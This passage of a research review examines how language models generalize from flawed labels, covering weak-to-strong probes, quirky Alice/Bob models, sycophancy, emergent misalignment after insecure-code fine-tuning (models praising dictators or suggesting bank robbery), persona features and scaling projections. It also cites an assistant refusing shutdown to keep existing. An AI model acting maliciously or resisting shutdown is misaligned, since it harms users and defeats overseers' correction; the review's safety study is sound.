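Yao and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy predicts student accuracy better than loss does. This is clear for Pythia but not for OLMo, where the two tie on helpfulness and loss has the stronger rank correlation on harmlessness. Probe accuracy and student accuracy also both rise early in pre-training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

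Another problem with treating this as evidence about fine-tuning is that Yao and colleagues describe the student as a linear head on a frozen model, although they also refer to fine-tuning it. If the rest of the model was frozen, the student was itself a linear probe, trained on flawed labels instead of correct ones, and we would expect its accuracy to follow that of the other probe.

They support their account with a theorem about a simplified network. If pre-training places the student close enough to the correct direction, training on weak labels keeps it nearby, and its expected squared distance from that direction approaches a value no higher than

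7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²,

where φ is the supervisor's systematic bias, μ is the strength of the pull towards the correct answer, and the other term comes from the step size δ and the noise G in the updates. More training doesn't remove the part due to bias. In their simulation, students that started with a correlation of 0.7 or more with the correct direction beat a supervisor whose correlation was 0.5. But those students were ahead of the supervisor before training began, so the simulation says little about how a student overtakes.

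### Right for Alice, wrong for Bob

A model that has learned to give wrong answers may still represent the right ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, making 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. When checking addition, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In film and product reviews, he looks for positive words instead of judging the sentiment.

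A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn either to detect the correct answer (the translator) or to predict the model's output (the simulator). Testing on Bob's prompts distinguishes the two. Probes in the middle layers mostly kept tracking the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the output instead. Choosing the layer with the best score on Alice's prompts could therefore select a probe that fails on Bob's, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer that scored nearly as well as the best one.

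In the hardest test, probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and applied to Bob's hardest, and the best method reached an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap between these two scores. This share was larger for more capable base models, which suggests that better models represent knowledge in a form that depends less on what they are about to output, at least when both kinds of answer appear in training.

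That condition makes the problem easier because half of the training encouraged the model to keep representing the truth, and the researchers knew which half. A developer whose labels contain the same mistake throughout has no Alice prompts to train a probe on, though easy questions that people can check may serve a similar purpose. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment on recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time.

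Probes that need no labels would avoid the problem, but one such method did not reliably find the truth. It looks for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including the hard ones for Bob that it was meant to handle. With more varied prompt wording, it failed entirely in Mistral 7B, while the best labelled method still recovered 83%.

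### Are human mistakes easier to copy?

Weak-to-strong experiments are encouraging about human supervision only if a small model's mistakes are about as easy to copy as a person's. Purely random mistakes don't prevent a model from learning the concept. If each label is flipped with probability ε, regardless of the text, a positive review is still labeled positive with probability 1 − ε. As long as ε is below one half, the best prediction of the label is the correct answer, so learning to imitate the labels is the same as learning the concept.

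Burns and colleagues used linear probes on science questions to compare errors that a student can reproduce with random errors. The supervisor probe could use only some of the numbers in the activations, while the student probe could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce every mistake the supervisor made, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. When the labels were equally accurate but their errors came from random flips, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites theoretical work in which a student similarly surpasses its supervisor because it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes.

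In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every prompt as an opinion ("I think this is incorrect"), so the student could copy it without any knowledge of the supervisor. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it. The student still had the same knowledge of the task, but the supervisor's answer, which competed with that knowledge, could now be read directly from the prompt.

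Human mistakes probably fall somewhere between these cases. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their training involves much more prediction of human opinions and misconceptions than of a particular small model's errors. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their results too optimistic, since larger students that tend not to copy a small model's errors may still copy people's.

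More recent evidence supports the concern. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) added competing features to a set of school mathematics problems and tested methods that train models without labels or with labels only for easy examples. A sycophancy feature lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with a punctuation feature, and within 2 points with a grammatical tense feature. The paper attributes the difference to sycophancy being more salient to the model than the other two features. If this hypothesis is correct, agreement with a person competes with truth more strongly than an arbitrary surface cue does.

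The results may also be optimistic because the correct answers, or very similar ones, probably appeared in the pre-training text. Burns and colleagues checked this with image models that had never seen class labels in pre-training. They trained linear probes on two of these models, using labels from an older classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The probes reached 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy, recovering 58% and 42% of the gap, respectively, so students can beat a supervisor without having seen the task's labels in pre-training. Whether they can also do so when the mistakes are human remains open, and Burns and colleagues propose to study this by having eight- or nine-year-olds label data for a strong model.

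## Broad misbehavior after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on flawed examples of one task can change its behavior on others. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

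### A narrow rule and a broad one

A model can fit the insecure-code data by learning either a narrow rule, to write insecure code when asked for code, or a broad rule, to act maliciously whatever the request. A developer who wants flawed programs to test a security scanner intends the narrow rule. The broad rule is more abstract because it applies across topics, so a preference for abstract features would do harm here.

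Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of vulnerable code, but had the user request it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the code was nearly identical, the difference must come from what the request implied about the person or system answering it.

A toy model shows how the broad rule can win even though it is never needed. Suppose a model answers maliciously with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

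z = −4 + b + wc.

Here b is a general tendency that affects every prompt, and c is 2 for requests for code and 0 for everything else. Both b and w start at zero. Every training example is a request for code, so each step of gradient descent raises w by twice as much as b. The term wc therefore accounts for four fifths of the increase in z on code, and b for one fifth. The increase in b also raises z by the same amount on all other prompts.

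| Stage of training | b | Malicious answers to code requests | Malicious answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Middle | 1.2 | 88% | 5.7% |
| Late | 2.0 | 99.8% | 12% |

No example in the data shows a harmless answer to another kind of request, so training doesn't push b back down. If c were 1 instead of 2, half of the increase would carry over. The outcome depends on how strongly the model separates code from other topics, compared with how easily training shifts its general character.

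Real models may favour the broad rule more than this. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). They found the broad one much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). This resembles simplicity bias, except that the simpler rule has wider consequences.

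### Persona features

The toy model assumes that a single quantity already controls malicious behaviour across topics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found something similar in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations. This is a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, here of 2.1 million. They then looked for directions that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects.

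One direction was named the "toxic persona" feature because it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made such answers less common. Its peak activation also distinguished prompts that asked for a transgressive persona from ordinary instructions, with an AUROC of 0.96.

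Wang and colleagues then tested whether this feature would help a model fit the training data. They added its direction to the original GPT-4o, changed nothing else, and measured the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost every correct-advice one. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss on bad car advice by strengthening a general persona. They did not compare this reduction with that from a narrow feature such as "wrong about cars", so the test doesn't show whether the general persona helps more.

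In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025), GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused broad misalignment. Because a reward carries much less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suggested that training was drawing on a representation the model already had.

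Fine-tuning may also weaken features that support good behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that many domains share directions for safe behaviour, and that training on insecure code erodes them. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* supports part of this account. Bad-advice training reduced the activity of a feature associated with ChatGPT's usual assistant role, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the affected models. But suppressing many of the features that were best at restoring good behaviour did little to misalign the original model, so losing them is probably not the whole cause.

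### The same direction in different models

If fine-tuning strengthens a trait that already exists, different harmful datasets should move a model along similar directions. In *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues report that removing this direction made many different misaligned models more aligned, and adding it misaligned the original model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that some of the attention heads involved were also in the same locations across separately fine-tuned models. At three of these locations, activations from one model could partly replace those from another.

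Nadaf looked for the trait before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations gave a four-dimensional persona subspace for each of four domains. These subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style overlapped more (0.801), but the shared persona subspace lay mostly outside the shared style subspace.

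Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. However, it also abolished the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The intervention therefore does not show that a model could learn the narrow rule while the broad trait is blocked.

Nadaf's own insecure-code experiments also failed to reproduce the usual finding that insecure code causes more misalignment than the educational version. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The first training step favoured misaligned answers slightly more for insecure code, but the models' eventual answers did not show this difference.

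### Thirteen models trained on insecure code

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether the effect depends on model size. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and trained a control version of each on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

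The table gives the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's, so a positive number means insecure code did additional harm. The two runs used different random seeds.

| Open model | Parameters (billions) | First run | Second run | Runs with significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1 |
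| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | missing | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

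Only two of the 12 open models were significantly misaligned in both runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o had a difference of 2.38. Across all 13 models, the difference correlated with parameter count at 0.67 (p = 0.012).

This correlation rests on few models. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o could account for it, and GPT-4o's size of 200 billion parameters is an outside estimate. The supposed threshold at 200 billion is imprecise because the next smaller model has 120 billion. Models of equal size also differed considerably. The two DeepSeek models averaged 3.74 and 1.82, and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models averaged 1.53 and −0.02.

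The apparent threshold also depends on the definition of size. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models. Both would rank below the 70-billion-parameter Llama models if size meant the number of parameters active for each token, and the threshold would disappear.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice. The correlation with size rose to 0.90 (p < 0.001), but all 12 models tested became significantly misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters. With these data, size predicted only how severe the effect was. Because the test questions also concerned harm and safety, some of the decline may reflect the medical training itself rather than a broader change in behavior.

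### Trends in other model families

OpenAI's results partly agree. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-4o family on bad health and car advice. The models' pre-training compute varied by a factor of about 100,000. The smallest models gave many incoherent and apparently misaligned answers even after training on correct advice, so their misalignment scores mostly reflected poor ability. Among models that answered coherently, misalignment generally increased with size.

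In *The devil in the details*, Dickson and colleagues (2025) studied smaller open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the larger models tended to be less misaligned, with a correlation of 0.63 in that direction, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.07). The study had only about a 49% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The result is too weak to establish that misalignment falls with size, but it does not support a steady rise from the smallest models upward.

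In *Model organisms for emergent misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models as small as 0.5 billion parameters on bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of insecure code. According to Wang and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. A model therefore does not need hundreds of billions of parameters to generalize broadly from harmful examples.

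### Dataset, learning rate and prior alignment

The choice of dataset can matter more than a large difference in size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code, but about 42% of its answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on medical data. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family, medical data led to 0–9% misaligned answers. The difference between the two models on medical data suggests an effect of size, but a study that used only insecure code would not have shown it.

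The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, is another confound. Schreiber and Goldstein chose a rate for each model with a standard formula, then trained every model for about the same number of steps. Reducing GPT-4o's rate to 3% of the default cut its misalignment by 76.5% while preserving 97.7% of what it learned about the task. Differences between models could therefore partly reflect their different learning rates.

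Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment in Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models usually rose as the loss on the harmful training data fell. A larger model that learns faster may look more prone to misalignment after 40 steps only because it has learned more of the training data. It would be fairer to compare models that have learned the narrow task equally well.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60). This is partly expected, since a model with a higher score can lose more. Initial alignment did not predict the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code versions (r = −0.15, p = 0.50), so the better-aligned models were probably more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. A study without a secure-code control could mistake that sensitivity for emergent misalignment.

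Even without these confounds, the reason for a size trend would be unclear. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models generalize from less data. A malicious persona could also become easier to extract in larger models, or stronger relative to narrow features, as harmfulness did in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. None of these studies measured how easily the persona could be extracted at different model sizes and compared that with the misalignment that followed.

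### Stopping before the broad trait develops

The toy model has nearly learned the narrow task halfway through training, but its malicious answers elsewhere continue to increase, so stopping early should prevent much of the broad effect with little loss of performance on the narrow task. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by saving copies of each model during training. For each of the seven runs that ended in significant misalignment, they chose the latest copy that was not significantly less aligned than its secure-code counterpart.

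These copies had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average. Five of the seven had learned at least 90%, and the other two 75% and 87%. However, a difference that is not significant can still be real. Schreiber and Goldstein also chose the stopping points after testing the copies for misalignment, so a developer would need to run similar tests during training.

Early stopping may also hide a tendency to misbehave instead of preventing it. Given system prompts to behave badly, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52–53% and well above the secure-code version's 21–27%. Early stopping worked better on DeepSeek-V3.1. Given a prompt to be evil, its early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for the secure-code version.

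Broad changes sometimes appear before a model has learned the narrow task. In two runs, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Llama-3.1-70B became less truthful when they had learned only 6% and 0% of the coding task, respectively, so early stopping could not help. Early stopping also failed to prevent general misalignment in models trained on medical data. The misalignment appeared on average after only 39% of the eventual reduction in loss, and no medical run could reach 90% of that reduction without it.

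Zhang and colleagues likewise found no easy way to separate learning the task from broad misalignment when fine-tuning on harmful financial advice. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that was better aligned at the same or lower loss. On their larger question sets, the biggest improvement in alignment was only about 2–4 points out of 100. Early stopping seems to work best when the harmful task is very different from the behaviour the developer wants to protect.

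Further training can reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues eliminated nearly all of GPT-4o's measured misalignment by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but the model kept more of its tendency to write insecure code than it did after training on secure code.

### Predictions from activations before fine-tuning

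A model with emergent misalignment may answer one question harmlessly and another very badly. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that a model's activations before the harmful training partly predict which questions it will later answer badly. They recorded the activations of 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on each test question, without any answer. They then used the squared projections of these activations onto 150 random directions to predict how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning on financial advice or insecure code.

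The predictions explained about 22–52% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting. Activations from the pre-trained model worked about as well as those from the chat model. Shuffling the scores removed the relationship, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Topic is a more likely explanation, because some questions invite harmful answers more than others and activations carry a lot of information about topic. Comparing these predictions with ones based only on the questions' wording would show how much the activations add. The method predicts differences between questions for a model already known to have been trained on harmful data. It doesn't predict whether a new dataset will cause broad misalignment, or whether a larger model will be more affected.

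### From shared words to shared themes

Older evidence about pre-training suggests why a lesson might spread further in a larger model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated which training texts would most increase the probability of a given answer. An influence function approximates the effect of adding one more copy of a text to the training data:

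influence ≈ ∇log p(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(text).

The two gradients give the directions in which changing the model's parameters would make the answer and the text, respectively, more likely, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The influence is large if learning the text also makes the answer more likely.

In one test, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying it wanted to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, all of the 20 most influential texts shared short sequences of tokens with this exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches that had "grown accustomed to existing" under their own authority. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top texts had similar themes to the exchange but shared few words with it. They included one in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay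 and one about a man close to death in a desert.

In a large model, an update from one text can affect thematically similar answers even when the wording differs. If fine-tuning works the same way, training on insecure code could encourage malicious answers on other subjects more strongly as models grow. But Grosse and colleagues analysed only pre-trained models, searched only part of the training text, and used an approximation that probably misses large reorganizations of a model's internal representations. The abstraction they found was also limited, since a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

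## Projecting the trends to more capable models

Whether a more capable model will follow the intended feature depends partly on how fast that feature becomes readable compared with competing cues. None of the studies described so far fitted error curves for both an intended feature and a competing cue in the same texts and models, so a projection has to assume at least one of the curves. The illustrative model below uses partly invented numbers to show how much the projection depends on that assumption.

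### When two error curves cross

Suppose the probe errors of both features follow power laws of the kind Wu and Wei fitted, with N in billions of parameters:

Intended feature: Eₜ = Aₜ · N^(−αₜ)

Cue: Eₛ = Aₛ · N^(−αₛ)

The two errors are equal when N^(αₜ − αₛ) = Aₜ/Aₛ, which happens at the size

N* = (Aₜ / Aₛ)^(1/(αₜ − αₛ)).

Suppose Aₜ is 0.15, about the fitted value for truth on Qwen2.5, and the cue has the invented values Aₛ = 0.02 and αₛ = 0.05. The intended feature's error is then 7.5 times the cue's at one billion parameters. If αₜ is 0.22, also about the value for truth on Qwen2.5, N* is 7.5^(1/0.17) billion parameters, or about 140 trillion. If αₜ is 0.396, close to the slope for Qwen3.5, N* is 7.5^(1/0.346) billion, or about 340 billion. The table gives the intended feature's error divided by the cue's.

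| Parameters (billions) | αₜ = 0.22 | αₜ = 0.396 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.7 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 32 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 340 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 140,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The cue is still well ahead at 32 billion parameters in both columns. Either slope is therefore compatible with the 37-feature contests, where the order of features barely changes between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, and we can't infer from that order whether a crossing is near.

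N* is so sensitive to the slopes because their difference appears in the denominator of an exponent. Wu and Wei give a standard error of 0.02 for the truth slope on Qwen2.5. Raising αₜ by that amount, from 0.22 to 0.24, lowers N* to about 40,000 billion, and reducing it to 0.20 raises N* to about 680,000 billion. N* depends just as much on the cue's slope, which nobody has measured. If αₛ were 0 instead of 0.05, N* would fall to about 9,500 billion, and if αₛ were 0.22 or more, the curves would never cross.

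The model also assumes that both errors can keep falling towards zero. Wu and Wei found no sign of a lower limit above 0.002 on Qwen2.5, but both errors are only 0.011 to 0.015 at the crossing. If 2% of the intended feature's labels were wrong at random, its measured error would stay above that range and the probes would never show a crossing.

The point where two probes' error curves cross can be predicted when the target model is close in size to the models already measured. Wu and Wei used Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters to predict that their two types of truth probe would be equally accurate on the 32-billion-parameter model at 9,300 labels. The measured curves crossed at 9,100. Over a longer range, fits to the three smallest models came within 0.02 of the measured error at 32 and 72 billion parameters in 15 of 22 cases, while assuming no change from the 3-billion-parameter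 model did so in 5. But a margin of 0.02 is too wide to locate a crossing when both probes' errors are below 0.02.

Fitting the ratio of the two errors is more direct. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) did this in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, training 255 language models on three collections of text and comparing how well the models predicted different kinds of text. They recommend interpreting the sign of the ratio's slope only if it is statistically significant when the fit is repeated on resampled data. Most series of probed models are probably too short to pass that test for two features with similar slopes.

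Some of Held and colleagues' curves crossed within the measured range. In models trained on one filtered web collection, for example, the curves for Canadian and Sri Lankan English crossed at about 3 × 10¹⁹ training operations. Across ten national varieties, models tended to improve faster, relative to US English, on those with more English speakers online (correlations of 0.82–0.84). A curve's slope may therefore depend on how common the feature is in the training text, and a new training mixture could change the slope.

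### Surface and abstract rivals

A surface cue such as length or language usually starts with a low error, so the intended feature has a large gap to close. If the intended feature's error falls only moderately faster with scale, the cue remains easier to read at any model size developers are likely to build soon. A larger model could still learn the intended rule earlier by making better use of a few counterexamples. The crossing model does not account for this effect.

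A competing feature that is also abstract may have a steep slope too, and it can then overtake truth as models grow. Suppose truth has A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, while "what most people believe" has A = 0.20 and α = 0.30 (invented numbers). Truth is easier to read up to about 36 billion parameters, and popular belief is easier above that. A developer who tested only models of 7 or 14 billion parameters would find truth easier to read and might expect the same of larger models. If the labels contain people's mistakes, popular belief also fits them better than truth does.

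Fitted curves for two abstract features cross at ordinary model sizes. Wu and Wei's constants for Qwen2.5 imply that sycophancy becomes easier to read than harmful prompt injections above about 2.6 billion parameters. The two features come from separate datasets and were never tested as rival predictors of the same labels, so the crossing doesn't show that fine-tuning would switch from one to the other.

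A narrow harmful rule and a broad malicious persona may be another case of abstract features competing with each other. The trends in emergent misalignment with model size are too confounded to estimate how that competition changes with scale.

### When both features are easy to read

Once both probe errors are close to zero, knowing which is lower barely helps predict what fine-tuning will learn. A feature can have a low probe error because there is little noise around it, even if it shifts the activations only slightly.

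Suppose a cue shifts the activations by 3 along its direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The intended feature shifts them by only 0.5, but the noise along its direction is 0.125. If the noise is normally distributed, the probe error is

1 − Φ(d / (σ√2)),

where d is the shift, σ the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The error is 0.017 for the cue and 0.002 for the intended feature, so the intended feature is easier to read. But early in training, the cue's larger shift contributes 36 times as much to a linear classifier's margin (the square of 3/0.5), so the classifier follows the cue.

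The power law also describes the error with a million labels, far more than most fine-tuning sets contain. With that many labels, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has a fitted error of 0.050 for sycophancy and 0.063 for prompt injection. With 1,000 labels, Wu and Wei's formula reverses the order, giving about 0.20 for sycophancy and 0.08 for prompt injection. Even at 72 billion parameters, sycophancy has the higher error with 1,000 labels. A projection based on codelength would account for this effect of the number of labels.

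The size of a feature's shift at the final token, just before the model answers, may be a better basis for projection. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* used linear probes at that token to rank features in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the rankings were similar to the one from fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B (rank correlations of 0.86–0.89). Rankings from probes on activations averaged over the passage were less similar (0.65–0.71). If the probes are fitted without a prompt that names the intended feature, neither measure captures that prompt's effect.

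Even a good measure of prominence does not always predict which feature a model will learn. When two features were nearly tied, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned, so behaviour may not switch cleanly at N*. Real data also contain more than two features that fit the labels. With six correlated features, probes and fine-tuning agreed less, and the ranking from pairs of features did not carry over in any simple way.

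### Parameter count and measured capability

Models from different families can have very different probe errors at the same parameter count, so parameter count is a poor scale for comparing them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses measured capability instead. It summarizes the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks with three numbers per model. These three numbers capture about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, a weighted average that reflects general ability, captures nearly 80% by itself.

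An observational scaling law links training compute C to a model's capabilities S, and those capabilities to its performance p on a new task:

S = θ · log C + ν

log(p / (1 − p)) = β · S + k

The constants θ and ν differ between families, while β and k are the same for all of them. Ten times as much compute raised the general-ability number by 0.52 in Llama-2 but only by 0.13 in OPT. The second equation doesn't involve compute, so researchers can also apply it to closed models such as GPT-4, whose training compute was not public. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on agent tasks.

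They also tested the method on four tasks where ability had seemed to emerge abruptly, such as unscrambling words. When they extrapolated from weaker to stronger models, predicting from capability gave a squared error 3 to 12 times smaller than predicting from compute. Their predictions, registered in May 2024, also held for later models, including one with 405 billion parameters. *Sloth*, published in 2025, extends the approach by estimating a few underlying skills from model size and training tokens, with a different efficiency for each model family.

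The crossing model could use S in place of log N only if each feature's probe error depended on capability in the same way across model families. That is uncertain. In *Did you lie*, for example, capability only partly explained how well detectors caught prompted lies. Ruan and colleagues studied prompted models and left fine-tuning to future work, so their results don't show that capability predicts which feature a model will learn.

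Benchmark scores can also rise for reasons mostly unrelated to general capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training on test tasks makes scores look more predictable but distorts comparisons over time. A model trained this way could appear more capable without representing any feature more clearly.

The way a model becomes more capable may also matter. When Held and colleagues enlarged the model without adding training text, the gaps between varieties of English changed. When they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more text, all varieties improved together and the gaps stayed almost the same. If features behaved this way, the cue would keep its lead with longer training. But Warstadt and colleagues found that more pre-training text made models less likely to follow surface cues over grammatical features. The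 two results need not conflict, because a 40-million-parameter model is very small and predicting text differs from choosing between features.

The power law itself may fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data and found that, after a suitable transformation, task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula covers all tasks, because performance improves steadily on some, levels off on others and gets worse on others. It instead uses a neural network trained on past accuracy curves, which predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a logistic curve.

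Probe results also vary. Factual self-awareness levelled off in the Pythia models, while truth kept becoming easier to read in Qwen2.5. If the intended feature's curve flattens before N*, the crossing never happens, even if the curve rose steeply among smaller models.

### Closed, sparse and post-trained models

Wu and Wei's main curves cover dense base models of up to 72 billion parameters, because developers have released few larger ones. Outsiders can't extend these curves to closed models, because probing requires access to a model's activations. A benchmark score can place a closed model on a capability scale, but it doesn't measure how readable the model's features are.

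Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, for which N could mean either total or active parameters. Wu and Wei's fitted lines imply that a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters has about the same probe error as a dense model with 13 or 14 billion, and that a Gemma-4 model with 26 billion total and 4 billion active parameters is equivalent to a dense model with about 15 billion. A hypothetical model with 1,000 billion total and 40 billion active parameters would be above an N* of 340 billion if N counts total parameters, but far below it if N counts only active ones.

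Post-training adds another uncertainty, because more of it doesn't reliably make truth easier to read. In OLMo-3, post-training lowered the error on truth from 0.111 to 0.096 at 7 billion parameters and from 0.072 to 0.062 at 32 billion. With a million labels, nearly all of this gain had appeared after the first stage, training on example answers. But two post-trained Qwen models with 27 billion parameters had errors about 0.005 higher than the value extrapolated from smaller Qwen3.5 base models.

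Even a modest change in slope would change the crossing point substantially. At 100,000 labels, the last-token probe's slope for truth was 0.27 in the Qwen2.5 base models and 0.30 in the chat versions. If the other constants of the illustrative model stayed the same, that difference would lower N* from about 9,500 billion to about 3,200 billion parameters. Post-training might also make the cue easier to read, which would raise N* again.

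### From one test to another

A larger model that avoids a shortcut on one test may still follow it on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three families of models on 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, a similar entailment dataset, and tracked accuracy on seven other datasets throughout training. A model that improves at its training task usually improves on other datasets too, so they removed the part of each score predictable from accuracy on the training task and correlated what remained between datasets.

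We might expect a positive correlation between the HANS and PAWS datasets, because both contain sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. The table gives their correlation.

| Model | Trained on MNLI | Trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.37 | −0.16 |
| OPT 13B | 0.39 | −0.10 |
| OPT 30B | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| OLMo2 7B | −0.28 | 0.29 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.59 | 0.00 |
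| OLMo2 32B | −0.49 | −0.32 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.84 | 0.54 |

The OPT results are hard to interpret because those models scored only 46–51% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The largest OLMo2 model is more informative because it did better than chance on both tests, and its PAWS score still tended to be lower when its HANS score was higher than expected. Across all the test pairs, Boglioni and colleagues found no sign that the correlations strengthen with model size.

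With so few training examples and only three runs per setting, individual correlations are noisy. But high accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset clearly did not guarantee it on another. OPT 30B, trained on SNLI, classified 86.0% of MNLI pairs correctly but only 49.7% of PAWS pairs. So an N* estimated from one dataset may not apply to another, even when the cue is nominally the same. SmolLM's results were more consistent across tests than those of a similarly sized OPT model that is several years older, so better training may make generalization more uniform even if size alone does not.
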